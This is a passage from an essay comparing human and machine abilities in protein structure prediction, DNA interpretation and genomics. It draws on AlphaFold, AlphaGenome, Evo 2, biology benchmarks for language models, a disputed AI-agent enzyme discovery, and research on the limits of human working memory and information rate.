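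**Placing the atoms.** The structure module converts the tables into a shape, treating each residue as a small rigid triangle made of three backbone atoms. According to *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine*, all the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and rotates them in eight rounds. The chain can break during this stage, which lets the network correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. The network also predicts the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ from one amino acid to another.

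In a process called recycling, AlphaFold's network feeds its output back in as input and runs again, normally three more times. To track how the predicted structure changed, Jumper and colleagues extracted a structure after each of the 48 Evoformer updates in all four passes, 192 in total. For a bacterial protein called LmrP, the final shape appeared within the first few updates. For ORF8, a small protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the helices and strands almost until the end. These intermediate shapes don't show how a real protein folds. Vargas-Rosales and Caflisch cite a study that found the folding pathways from such programs inconsistent with experiments.

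**Estimating confidence.** The network gives each residue a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts how accurate the distances around that residue will be. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.76. Jumper and colleagues trained five versions of the network, ran them all and kept the structure with the highest confidence. A conventional physics program then repaired small faults such as badly joined residues, which made the structures more chemically plausible but didn't improve their accuracy scores.

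Not counting the database search, AlphaFold takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein with 384 residues, a calculation that would take a person far longer than a lifetime by hand.

### How accurate the predictions are

AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14 in 2020. Jumper and colleagues report the typical distance between predicted and measured backbone positions, leaving out the worst 5 per cent of residues in each protein. Over 87 domains, the median was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 for the next best group. In CASP's own ranking by summed z-scores, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the second group 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

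One objection to step 3, the claim that machines can do the task, is that the network was trained on similar structures. Vargas-Rosales and Caflisch come close to this view when they argue that AlphaFold 2 is best understood as an excellent method of fold recognition, because the archive of measured structures already contained nearly every shape that a single domain takes. In 2005 Zhang and Skolnick had claimed that the archive was complete enough to solve the problem if programs could find the right template for each sequence.

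The CASP14 results partly support this. Pearce and Zhang report that AlphaFold 2 reached experimental quality for 77 per cent of the proteins that had a usable template and about 35 per cent of those that did not. So templates, or something associated with them, made a large difference. But in the previous three rounds the best groups had averaged 20 per cent with a usable template and zero without one, and the rise from zero is hard to explain as better lookup. Jumper and colleagues also tested 3,144 newer chains, after removing any with a close relative in the training data, and the median error was still only 1.46 ångströms.

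Neither test completely rules out recognition, because a protein with no close relative in the archive can still share its general fold with something there. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* cautions that the success was mainly on targets at least distantly related to known structures. Step 3 therefore holds for most ordinary domains, but the evidence is weaker for proteins that are new in every respect. Even if AlphaFold 2 mostly recognises folds, it recognises them where experts and earlier programs with much the same archive could not, and it places the atoms much more accurately.

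### AlphaFold 3 and the latest CASP rounds

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, predicts structures that combine proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It still uses an alignment, but most of its computation is on the table of pairs. It replaces the structure module with a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use. The diffusion model starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step until a structure remains.

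AlphaFold 3 improved only slightly on AlphaFold 2 for single proteins. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, compared the programs on the 2024 targets and found an average GDT_TS of 87.1 for AlphaFold 3 and about 85.5 for AlphaFold 2. For complexes of several chains, he used DockQ, which scores the fit between chains from 0 to 1. AlphaFold 3 averaged 0.53, against 0.46 for a standard version of AlphaFold 2. This advantage disappeared when another team ran AlphaFold 2 thousands of times per target and selected from the results.

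Elofsson also tried to improve on the automatic AlphaFold 3 entry by running the model more times, inspecting the structures and choosing which ones to submit. This made no significant difference, whereas in 2002 the best human groups were well ahead of every automatic server.

CASP's organisers write that the 2024 results suggest "a performance plateau". For single domains, this may be partly because little remains to gain. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that predictions tended to agree less well with poor-quality measured structures, and it suggests that disagreements could help to find errors in the measurements. If some of the reference structures are wrong, even a perfect predictor would score below 100.

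The organisers see much more room for improvement elsewhere. For the 2026 round they asked for large assemblies, proteins from viruses and complexes in which an antibody binds its target. Mao and Yang reported from the conference in Rome that the Tianjin team came first for single chains, protein complexes and immune complexes. Their article gives rankings but no scores, so it doesn't show whether anyone did better than in 2024.

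### Where the predictions fail

**Few related sequences.** Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially when the alignment contained fewer than about 30 sequences, while adding sequences beyond about 100 helped little. When they repeated the CASP14 predictions without two large databases of sequences from soil, seawater and similar samples, the mean score fell by 6.1 GDT points. Most targets hardly changed, but a few shifted by more than 20 points. In 2024 the CASP assessors still found lower accuracy on targets whose alignments contained few sequences. Viral proteins are a common example, because many evolve quickly and have few recognisable relatives.

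Some newer programs replace the alignment with a protein language model, which is trained on huge numbers of sequences roughly as a chatbot is trained on text. Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, trained one on about 2.8 billion sequences and built a structure predictor, ESMFold2, on it. Biohub claims leading results on benchmarks of how proteins bind to one another. In this approach, the evolutionary information comes from the training data instead of the input, so it may not help much with a protein that has few relatives anywhere. In CASP16, two years earlier, no group relied on a language model alone, and groups that included one did no better than the others.

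**Several shapes.** A fold-switching protein changes between two different stable shapes. AlphaFold 2 tends to predict only one of them, often with high confidence. Chakravarty, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, generated more than 280,000 models with several versions of AlphaFold. They found both shapes for about 35 per cent of the fold-switching proteins that were probably in the training data, but for only one of the seven outside it. That second sample is small, but this is the best evidence for the retrieval objection, because the program seems to do better when the second shape was in its training data.

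Vargas-Rosales and Caflisch report that AlphaFold 2 is overconfident about thousands of disordered regions that fold only after they bind to something or after the cell modifies them. In these cases, the predicted shape may be real but temporary. For a turkey virus protein in CASP16, many groups predicted a helix where the measurement showed a flexible loop, and the assessors thought the helix might be a second shape the protein also takes.

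**Single mutations.** Changing one letter of a sequence can ruin a protein, but it barely changes the alignment of hundreds of sequences that AlphaFold uses, so the predicted structure often stays almost the same. Pak, Ivankov and colleagues (2023), in *Using AlphaFold to predict the impact of single mutations on protein stability and function*, compared changes in AlphaFold's confidence score with measured changes in stability and found very weak correlation or none. The confidence score may be the wrong measure. McBride and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold2 can predict single-mutation effects*, instead measured how much the predicted shape bends near the mutation. Across 3,901 structures, this correlated with the bending in measured structures. Their result holds on average, which isn't enough for a doctor assessing one mutation in one patient.

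Cutting a protein short can cause the same kind of error. One CASP16 target was a piece of a long viral protein, cut through the middle of a domain. In the experimental structure, the leftover part of that domain had folded back and joined the neighbouring one. Most groups predicted that it would stick out as a long helix, apparently much as it would in the complete protein. Four of the five models from Björn Wallner's group correctly showed it folded back, as did a few models from other groups.

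**Physically impossible structures.** When Elofsson used AlphaFold 3 to predict complexes of several RNA chains, 309 of the 420 models had overlapping chains, with different atoms occupying the same space. He could identify the faulty models from the program's own scores, but he had to discard them and rerun the program until he had five usable models for each target.

Impossible results for small molecules are harder to spot. Vargas-Rosales and Caflisch describe a study in which researchers altered the pockets where small molecules attach to proteins. The researchers concluded that AlphaFold 3 relies on general patterns in known proteins and does not work out whether the molecule would bind. They could use only a limited web version of the program, so a fuller test might give a different result. If the finding holds, AlphaFold 3 can predict the right structure without representing the forces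 that produce it. That matters for step 1, the claim that the task demands intelligence, because a person who understood those forces would expect that a ruined pocket would no longer bind the molecule.

### What the success rested on

AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that laboratories had released by April 2018. Almost none of the researchers who measured them were trying to train a neural network. Jumper and colleagues put the number of different proteins with measured structures at around 100,000 and say that each took months to years of work. At six months each, the total would be 50,000 years of labour.

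More measurements still improve predictions. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports an experiment with OpenFold3, an open program modelled on AlphaFold 3. Five drug companies let the program train on 20,167 confidential structures, most of which show a protein bound to a drug-like molecule. On 1,056 test structures, the share of highly accurate predictions rose from about a third to more than half. The work has not yet passed peer review, and outside researchers can't freely test the retrained program. But the improvement came from new data, not a new design, which suggests that a lack of measurements limited the earlier version.

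The evolutionary data came from decades of sequencing, much of it done for other purposes. Someone also had to see that the data would be useful. The Scientist credits the biologist Martin Steinegger with suggesting that DeepMind use the largest of the sequence databases, which includes proteins from soil and seawater.

People also designed the network around what they knew about proteins. They had it compare related sequences, update distances in triangles of amino acids and let the chain break while it takes shape. When Jumper and colleagues removed such components one at a time, they found that many of them contributed to the accuracy. But the network still had to learn a good deal by itself. Older programs scored structures higher for having hydrogen bonds, which Pauling had relied on to find his helix. AlphaFold 2 has no such rule but still places hydrogen bonds correctly.

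Some of AlphaFold's training data came from its own predictions. Jumper and colleagues used an early version of the network to predict about 350,000 protein structures that nobody had measured. They filtered out the more doubtful predictions, then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of its examples from the remaining predictions and one quarter from measured structures. The new network was considerably more accurate than one trained on measured structures alone.

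## What people and machines can read in DNA

AlphaFold starts from a protein's sequence, which biologists usually get by translating DNA. Reading DNA also involves other tasks, from determining its letters to predicting how a change in one letter will affect a particular person. People can do the easier tasks with a pencil, but both people and machines do badly at the hardest ones.

| Task | People | Programs |
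|---|---|---|
| Determining the letters | Read short stretches by eye from gels | Read whole genomes |
| Translating a coding sequence | Can do it from memory | Do it instantly |
| Finding the genes in a genome | Do it well with databases and software | Find most coding letters but often get part of a gene wrong |
| Predicting what regulatory DNA does | Recognise a few patterns | Predict many laboratory measurements well |
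| Predicting differences in gene activity between individuals | No known success from the letters alone | Do poorly on genes for which they have no data from many people |

### Determining the letters

People read the early DNA sequences by eye. In the method that Frederick Sanger's laboratory in Cambridge published in 1977, a researcher makes many partial copies of a strand of DNA in four test tubes. Each tube contains some defective units of one letter, and a copy stops growing once it includes one. Every fragment in the A tube ends in A, every fragment in the C tube ends in C, and so on. An electric field then pulls the fragments through a slab of gel in four parallel lanes. Short fragments travel further than long ones, and a radioactive label makes fragments of the same length show up as a dark band on film.

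The researcher starts with the shortest fragments, at the bottom of the gel, and notes which lane holds each successive band. If the bands appear in the order G, A, T, T, the copy starts with GATT. One gel gave a few hundred letters. From the late 1980s, machines detected fluorescent dyes instead, and programs recorded the letters. With either method, producing the fragments through chemistry is harder than reading them.

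### Translating a gene by hand

The gene for beta-globin, one of the chains in the oxygen-carrying protein haemoglobin, has a coding sequence that begins:

ATG GTG CAT CTG ACT CCT GAG GAG AAG TCT

In the table of 64 three-letter groups, ATG stands for methionine, GTG for valine, CAT for histidine, CTG for leucine, ACT for threonine and CCT for proline. The two GAGs are both glutamate, AAG is lysine and TCT is serine. Changing a single letter in the first GAG can have very different results:

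| Change to the first GAG | Letters from that point | Amino acids from that point |
|---|---|---|
| None | GAG GAG AAG TCT | glutamate, glutamate, lysine, serine |
| The last G becomes A | GAA GAG AAG TCT | glutamate, glutamate, lysine, serine |
| The A becomes T | GTG GAG AAG TCT | valine, glutamate, lysine, serine |
| The first G becomes T | TAG | none, because the chain ends |
| The A is missing | GGG AGA AGT CT | glycine, arginine, serine and so on |

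The change from A to T causes sickle cell disease in people who inherit it from both parents. It replaces glutamate, which has a negative charge, with valine, which repels water. The altered haemoglobin molecules stick together after they release their oxygen, forming long fibres that bend red blood cells into a sickle shape.

A reader can find the new amino acid in the table of 64 groups within seconds, but the table gives no reason to expect the fibres that haemoglobin forms in sickle-cell disease. Biologists found the cause by starting from patients. In 1949 Pauling and his colleagues showed that haemoglobin from people with the disease had a different electric charge, and Vernon Ingram identified the altered amino acid a few years later, before anyone had worked out the genetic code. The shape of a single haemoglobin molecule hardly changes, so even an accurate structure prediction would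 not by itself reveal the disease.

### Finding genes

Someone has to find a gene before translating it. This is fairly easy in bacteria, where most genes run without a break. Three of the 64 three-letter groups signal the end of a chain, so an end signal should appear about every 21 groups in random DNA. The chance that 300 random groups in a row include none is (61/64)^300, or about one in two million. A long stretch without an end signal is therefore probably a gene, and a patient person could look for such stretches on a printout.

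Human genes are much harder to find because they come in pieces. The cell keeps some pieces, called exons, and cuts out others, called introns. A typical coding exon has about 150 letters, or 50 groups, and a random stretch that long has about a 9 per cent chance of containing no end signal. Introns can be thousands of letters long. Nearly all begin with GT and end with AG, but each of these pairs also appears by chance about once in every 16 positions. The cell can also join the exons of one gene in several ways to make different proteins.

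Expert annotators mark where genes begin and end by comparing the genome with known proteins and with the sequences of RNA copies that laboratories have extracted from cells, rather than relying on the DNA letters alone. If an RNA copy matches the genome in five separate places, those places are probably five exons of one gene.

In 2005 the organisers of EGASP, a blind test much like CASP, compared programs with human annotators. Eighteen groups predicted the genes in regions that made up about 1 per cent of the human genome. The organisers scored the predictions against an annotation by the GENCODE project, which was largely the work of human experts and was hidden from the groups until they submitted. The best programs found about 90 per cent of the coding letters, and about 90 per cent of the letters they marked as coding were correct. But they got at least one complete version of the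 protein-coding sequence right for only about 70 per cent of genes. Accuracy fell to between 40 and 50 per cent when the organisers counted all the versions a cell can make.

Small errors add up over a whole gene. If a program gets each exon right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all of a ten-exon gene right only 60 per cent of the time.

Programs scored against human work cannot beat the humans, so the organisers also ran a laboratory check. They selected 221 exons that programs had predicted but the annotators had not, and looked for them in RNA from cells. They confirmed 3.2 per cent, or about seven. Some of the others may be real but unused in the tissues tested, though most were probably mistakes. The most accurate programs used RNA and protein sequences, as the annotators did.

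Programs have improved since. In 2019 a group led by researchers at the sequencing company Illumina introduced SpliceAI, a neural network that predicts whether an exon begins or ends at a given position, using only the surrounding DNA letters, up to 10,000 of them. When the researchers set the number of predictions equal to the number of real boundaries in the test genes, 95 per cent of the predictions were correct. No person is known to have come close to this accuracy by reading the letters.

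GENCODE still combines manual and automatic work. Its reference list has a little under 20,000 human protein-coding genes, and annotators continue to examine individual cases. In 2024, after a large experiment that sequenced long RNA copies, the project added nearly 18,000 genes that produce RNA but no known protein. No team could have assessed that much data entirely by hand, so people increasingly write the rules for the automatic work and check doubtful results.

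### Why inspection fails for regulatory DNA

Most mammals stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, after weaning. Many adults of European descent keep making it because they have a T where others have a C, about 14,000 letters from the start of the lactase gene. The letter lies in an intron of a different gene and does not change any protein. No one had picked it out by looking at the sequence before 2002, when a group working mainly with Finnish families found it by comparing the DNA of people who could digest milk with that of people who could not.

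It is hard to tell which gene a change in regulatory DNA affects, partly because the gene can be a million letters away. The DNA folds and brings the two together. One stretch of regulatory DNA controls a gene called *Sonic hedgehog* in developing limbs from about that distance, and single-letter changes in it can cause extra fingers. The human genome has roughly seven protein-coding genes per million letters, so a change could plausibly affect any of about 14 genes within a million letters on either side, and the affected gene is not always the nearest.

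The effect also depends on the type of cell, so it can't be predicted from the genome alone. The lactase letter, for example, matters in the intestine. A liver cell and a nerve cell contain the same DNA but different sets of transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and turn genes up or down.

Transcription factors recognise short patterns, often six to twelve letters long, and a person can memorise some of them. But a particular six-letter pattern should appear by chance about once every 4,096 positions, or more than 700,000 times in three billion letters. A factor usually attaches to only a small fraction of the places that match its pattern. Where it attaches depends on how tightly the cell has packed the DNA and which other factors are nearby. If a gene has ten sites near it, each occupied or empty, there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, before allowing for the sites' order and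 spacing.

### How AlphaGenome predicts laboratory measurements

In 2025, Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome, a model trained to predict the results of thousands of laboratory experiments on a stretch of DNA. Some record how much RNA a cell makes from each position. Others record where the DNA is loosely packed, where transcription factors attach, where exons begin and end, or which distant stretches touch.

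AlphaGenome takes a sequence of up to about a million DNA letters as input. Its first layers scan the sequence for short patterns, such as those that transcription factors bind to, and gradually compress it until each position represents 128 letters. A million letters then take up about 8,000 positions, and a regulatory stretch half a million letters from a gene is about 3,900 positions away. The middle layers use a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to combine information from any of these positions. The last layers expand the result, in many cases back to individual letters.

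For human DNA, the network outputs nearly 6,000 tracks. Each track is a series of predicted values along the sequence for one kind of measurement in one cell type or tissue, so the same letters can give different results in liver and brain. During training, the developers compared the predictions with real measurements and adjusted the network to reduce the error. They then trained a final version to reproduce the combined predictions of several earlier ones, including predictions for sequences with random mutations.

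To estimate the effect of a mutation, a researcher runs the network once with the original letter and once with the new one, then compares the tracks. For the lactase letter, the researcher would compare the predicted RNA from the lactase gene in intestinal tissue when the letter is C and when it is T.

In their 2025 preprint, the developers compared AlphaGenome with the best existing model for each task. AlphaGenome did better on 22 of 24 tests of predicting tracks, and equalled or beat the other models on 24 of 26 tests of predicting the effects of mutations. One test used DNA letters associated with higher or lower gene activity. The developers set a cut-off at which the predicted direction was correct 90 per cent of the time. AlphaGenome's predictions passed it for 41 per cent of the letters, compared with 19 per cent for Borzoi, an earlier model.

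The developers also tested AlphaGenome on mutations from patients with a type of leukaemia. It predicted that the mutations would create a place for a transcription factor called MYB to attach, which would turn on a nearby cancer gene. Biologists had already found this in the laboratory.

These results support step 3, the claim that machines can do the task, though the developers compared the model with other programs and with experiments, not with people. They also acknowledged that regulatory DNA more than 100,000 letters from its gene remained difficult, so although the network takes in a million letters, it may not have learned to use all of them.

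### How Evo 2 predicts the next letter

The Arc Institute in California and its partners released Evo 2 in 2025. They trained it on DNA sequences alone, using about 9.3 trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes of bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. At each position, the network assigned a probability to each possible next letter, and training adjusted it to give a higher probability to the letter that actually followed.

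The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its letters, each given the letters before it. Researchers can use this to score a mutation without any further training:

score = log P(mutated sequence) − log P(original sequence)

Suppose the model gives three successive letters probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, for a combined probability of 0.648. A mutation replaces the first letter with one that has a probability of 0.02. The second letter now fits its surroundings less well, so its probability falls to 0.5, while the third stays at 0.9. The combined probability is now 0.009, which makes the mutated version 72 times less likely than the original. The score is the base-10 logarithm of 0.009/0.648, or about −1.9.

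A low score can suggest that a mutation is harmful, because natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations, making them rare in the genomes of living organisms. AlphaFold relies on much the same fact when it compares related proteins. But rare mutations are not always harmful. The lactase change is rare among mammals but useful to people who drink milk, and a model trained in this way might give it a low score.

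The developers tested Evo 2 on BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly increase the risk of breast cancer. The Arc Institute reported that the model could separate harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones with more than 90 per cent accuracy. On a broader set of mutations from medical databases, specialised programs such as AlphaMissense did better than Evo 2 on single-letter changes in coding DNA, but Evo 2 did better on insertions and deletions, which many of those programs cannot score.

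Evo 2 also learned part of the genetic code without being given the table. In some single-celled organisms, three-letter groups that normally end a chain stand for an amino acid instead, and the model's scores changed accordingly when it had enough of the surrounding genome. The developers then trained a small additional program to find exons from the model's internal signals. On species left out of its training, the program scored from 0.91 to 0.99 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Other internal signals responded to the parts of genes that code for alpha helices, the structure Pauling found by folding paper.

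Next-letter training seems to help less with human regulatory DNA, where the letters often differ between related species and selection leaves a weaker trace. DART-Eval, a 2024 comparison by Stanford researchers, tested several earlier DNA language models on regulatory tasks. The models performed inconsistently and had no compelling advantage over simpler ones that needed far less computing. Evo 2 is much larger and came later, so these results don't settle how well it does.

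### Predicting differences between individuals

A model can do well on these benchmarks and still fail to predict which of two people has the more active version of a gene. Most models were trained on one reference genome, in which thousands of genes differ greatly from one another. Two people's copies of the same gene differ at roughly one letter in a thousand, and most of those differences have no effect.

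Two groups tested this in 2023. Sasse and colleagues used the genomes of 839 people and measurements of gene activity in their brain tissue. They gave the sequences to Enformer, a predecessor of AlphaGenome, and checked whether it correctly ranked the people by the activity of each gene. Enformer predicted fairly well which genes were generally more active than others. For many genes, however, its ranking of people was no better than chance, and for a substantial number it tended to predict higher activity for people who had lower activity. Huang and colleagues tested four models on data from 421 people and found similar problems.

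Getting the direction wrong is worse than missing a small effect. It suggests the model had identified a letter that matters without learning what the letter does. Much simpler statistical methods, which use data on a single gene from many people and add up the effects of common variants, did better on that gene, but they cannot make predictions for a gene without such data.

An obvious fix was to train the networks on many people's genomes too. Drusinsky and colleagues reported in 2024 that a version of Enformer retrained this way came close, for most genes, to the highest accuracy that nearby inherited differences would allow. Rastogi and colleagues found that a similar approach improved predictions for new people, but mainly for genes already in the training data. The networks seem to have learned facts about particular genes more than a rule that applies to all of them.

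AlphaGenome is better than earlier models at predicting the direction of single changes, which addresses part of the criticism. But Google DeepMind warned on release that it had not designed or validated the model for predicting individual genomes.

No program could achieve a perfect score on this task from DNA alone, because gene activity also varies with age, diet, illness and time of day, and differs even between identical twins. The models' failures therefore partly reflect a task limit, the best performance any system could reach with the information available. This limit does not explain reversed predictions for genes with a strong inherited effect.

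### General language models and human experts

AlphaGenome and Evo 2 have not been compared directly with experts, but general-purpose language models have in recent tests, because they can write code, search databases and use the same software as a biologist. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions about real biological data, most of it from DNA or RNA sequencing. Some ask which samples come from a given individual's parents, which organ a set of cells came from, or which gene researchers had disabled.

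The question writers took the answers from known facts about the samples, so a question could have a correct answer even if no expert could find it. They also had to show that the data contained a relevant signal. Up to five experts tried each question. Of the 99 questions left after Anthropic removed four faulty ones, at least one expert solved 76 and none solved the other 23. Each model attempted every question five times, and only the final answer counted.

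Claude Mythos Preview, the best of the models tested in April 2026, solved 30 per cent of the 23 questions that the experts had failed to solve. Anthropic concludes that its models match human experts and outperform them on some tasks. But people score zero on those 23 questions by definition, so any correct answer makes the model look superhuman, even if it would fail on questions that the experts found easy.

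The scores for an older model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, help show the size of this effect. It averaged 77.4 per cent on the 76 questions that people had solved and 23.5 per cent on the other 23. Its average over all 99 questions comes to about 65 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the experts. The experts' figure is also generous, since it counts a question as solved if any of up to five people got it right. A fairer comparison would use the average score of a single expert with the same tools and a fixed amount of time.

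The models were also less reliable on the harder questions. Of the human-solvable questions that Opus 4.6 answered correctly at least once, it got 86 per cent right in at least four of its five attempts. Of the questions that had defeated the experts but that it answered correctly at least once, it got 44 per cent right in at least four attempts and another 44 per cent right only once or twice. Anthropic had Mythos Preview analyse the results, and this analysis described many of the correct answers on the harder set as ones a model "stumbles onto".

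Some of the models' success came from broad knowledge. Opus 4.6 could sometimes use what it had learned from biology papers where a person would have needed to combine several databases. It also recognised some sequences directly, while the experts used software to identify them. Anthropic points out that people also recognise sequences directly. A scientist noticed the letters TATA recurring just before genes, which led to the discovery of the first promoter (a stretch of DNA where the cell starts copying a gene) in organisms whose cells have a nucleus.

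When Opus 4.6 was unsure, it often tried several methods and chose the answer most of them agreed on, much as experts in CASP had done with predictions from automated servers.

CompBioBench, a benchmark from the drug companies Genentech and Roche, has 100 similar tasks. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 solved 81 per cent of them, and 69 per cent of the hardest ones. The models used databases and biological software on both benchmarks, so the results don't show how much a language model can read from the DNA letters without tools.

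### A disputed discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that its models had found something in DNA that scientists had missed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the work as done "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The discovery concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool, has a distinctive series of repeats in its DNA.

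The researchers asked Claude to search for interesting new examples of these enzymes. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the search covered 1.9 billion clusters of protein sequences. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and chose 20 of them for closer study.

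SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* describes how one agent sent another to check the DNA just in front of an unusual group of these genes. The instructions did not mention repeats, but the second agent loaded the letters as ordinary text and noticed a short pattern that recurred after long gaps. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps and compared the arrangement with known systems. Yoon and colleagues traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which is some evidence that the model recognised the pattern in the letters themselves.

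Anthropic named the system ART. It consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene for a protein of unknown function, and 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. The gaps between repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR, and the system lacks the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins. Laboratory work and earlier data indicate that the repeated region produces a set of short RNAs. According to SMARTmania, the team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active. Nobody knows what the system does, and the work has not passed peer review.

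A 2021 article in the *Journal of Virology* had already described an enzyme of this type and a non-coding region beside it, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. The new claim is that the repeats, the enzyme and the neighbouring gene together form a family of systems.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had also found this. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he first identified the enzymes in 2022, and his group found the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He says they used the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its AI located by itself. The work was unpublished, but he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts to Claude.

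In a CNN interview carried by Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre said that information from his group might have reached the model through training, but he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work. He thought it more plausible that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. According to The Insider, Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not trained on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. Outsiders cannot easily check either explanation without the training data and the full record of how the researchers set up the search.

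People contributed more than a single prompt. They chose the family of enzymes, built the system in which the agents worked and did all the laboratory experiments. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that leading experts had guided the agents and that AI was better at finding rare items in large amounts of data than at making imaginative breakthroughs. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave the model more credit, because it had to judge for itself what was interesting in the data.

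Other scientists think noticing the pattern was the easier part. Bonnie Berger, who co-wrote the proof that protein folding is NP-hard, says in TecnoAndroid's *Claude scopre un enzima simile a CRISPR* that researchers find interesting sequence patterns fairly often and that the bottleneck is working out what they do. Working out what the CRISPR repeats do took about twenty years after they were first seen.

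Even if Anthropic's account is fully correct, ART is weak evidence for step 2, the claim that no unaided person can do these tasks. People first noticed CRISPR as an odd set of repeats, and the repeats in ART are visible to anyone who looks at the right few thousand letters. The difficulty was finding those letters among so many sequences, and Anthropic itself estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for this kind of search. If Mestre is right about the dates, people had already found the system, though he too had worked extensively with Claude.

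## What a brain can compute alone and with tools

No person could have found ART by reading the sequences, because people take in information slowly and can hold very little in mind at once. Psychologists have measured both limits, which are the best available explanation for step 2, the claim that no unaided person can do these tasks.

### How much a person can hold in mind

Working memory holds information for a few seconds while someone uses it, such as the partial results in mental arithmetic. The best-known estimate of its size comes from psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper "The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two". *Artificial Stupidity* summarises the estimate as about 7 ± 2 concepts.

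Miller compared two kinds of experiment. In one, people heard a list of digits or words and repeated it. In the other, they identified single stimuli, such as tones of different pitch. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* puts the average capacity in the second kind at about 2.5 bits. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so 2.5 bits corresponds to about six options (2^2.5). With many more than six tones, people start to confuse them.

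When recalling lists, by contrast, people can repeat nearly as many words as digits, although a word carries far more bits. Miller concluded that the limit is on the number of "chunks", meaning units that a person already knows. The letters FBICIAUSA are nine chunks to someone who has never seen the abbreviations and three to most Americans. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that made it hard for people to group or rehearse the items, and lowered the estimate to about four chunks.

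Practice can make the chunks much larger. In 1980 Ericsson, Chase and Faloon described a student who could repeat 7 digits at first and 79 after about 230 hours of training. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six. Chase and Simon had found a similar effect in chess in 1973. After looking at a position for five seconds, a chess master could put about 16 of its roughly 24 pieces back correctly, but he did no better than a beginner when the pieces were placed at random.

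This probably explains much of Murzin's success at fold recognition. A fold he knew well could be a single chunk to him, however many residues it contained. An expert has no such chunk for a protein unlike any known structure, so expertise may help as little there as it helped the chess master with the random board.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits a second. They count the different actions a person could choose among in a given time and ignore any variation that makes no difference to the task. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. English words average about five characters, and each character carries only about 1 bit, because readers can usually guess the next letter:

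2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

How hard a typist strikes each key doesn't affect the text, so the force doesn't count. Typists slow down sharply when they type random letters.

To check that slow fingers were not to blame, Zheng and Meister turned to people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The competitor first studies the cube, then covers their eyes and solves it from memory. In one record of 12.78 seconds, the inspection took about 5.5. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. The same method gives these rates for other activities:

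| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes (record) | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | about 7 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards (record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

"About 10" is therefore a round number for a range from 5 to 50 bits a second. Even 50 is tiny compared with what the senses take in. Zheng and Meister estimate that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10.

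They attribute much of this difference to people thinking about one thing at a time, while the eye and the early visual areas of the brain process many parts of an image at once. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a large advantage. Nobody knows why thought works this way. Meister told Scientific American that a thousand parallel thoughts, each at 10 bits a second, would make the difference smaller.

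### Disputes over the estimate

Estimates of how much information speech carries depend on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites one estimate of about 39 bits a second, based on sounds, and another of about 13, based on words. Both could be right, because a listener who wants only the meaning can ignore many differences between sounds.

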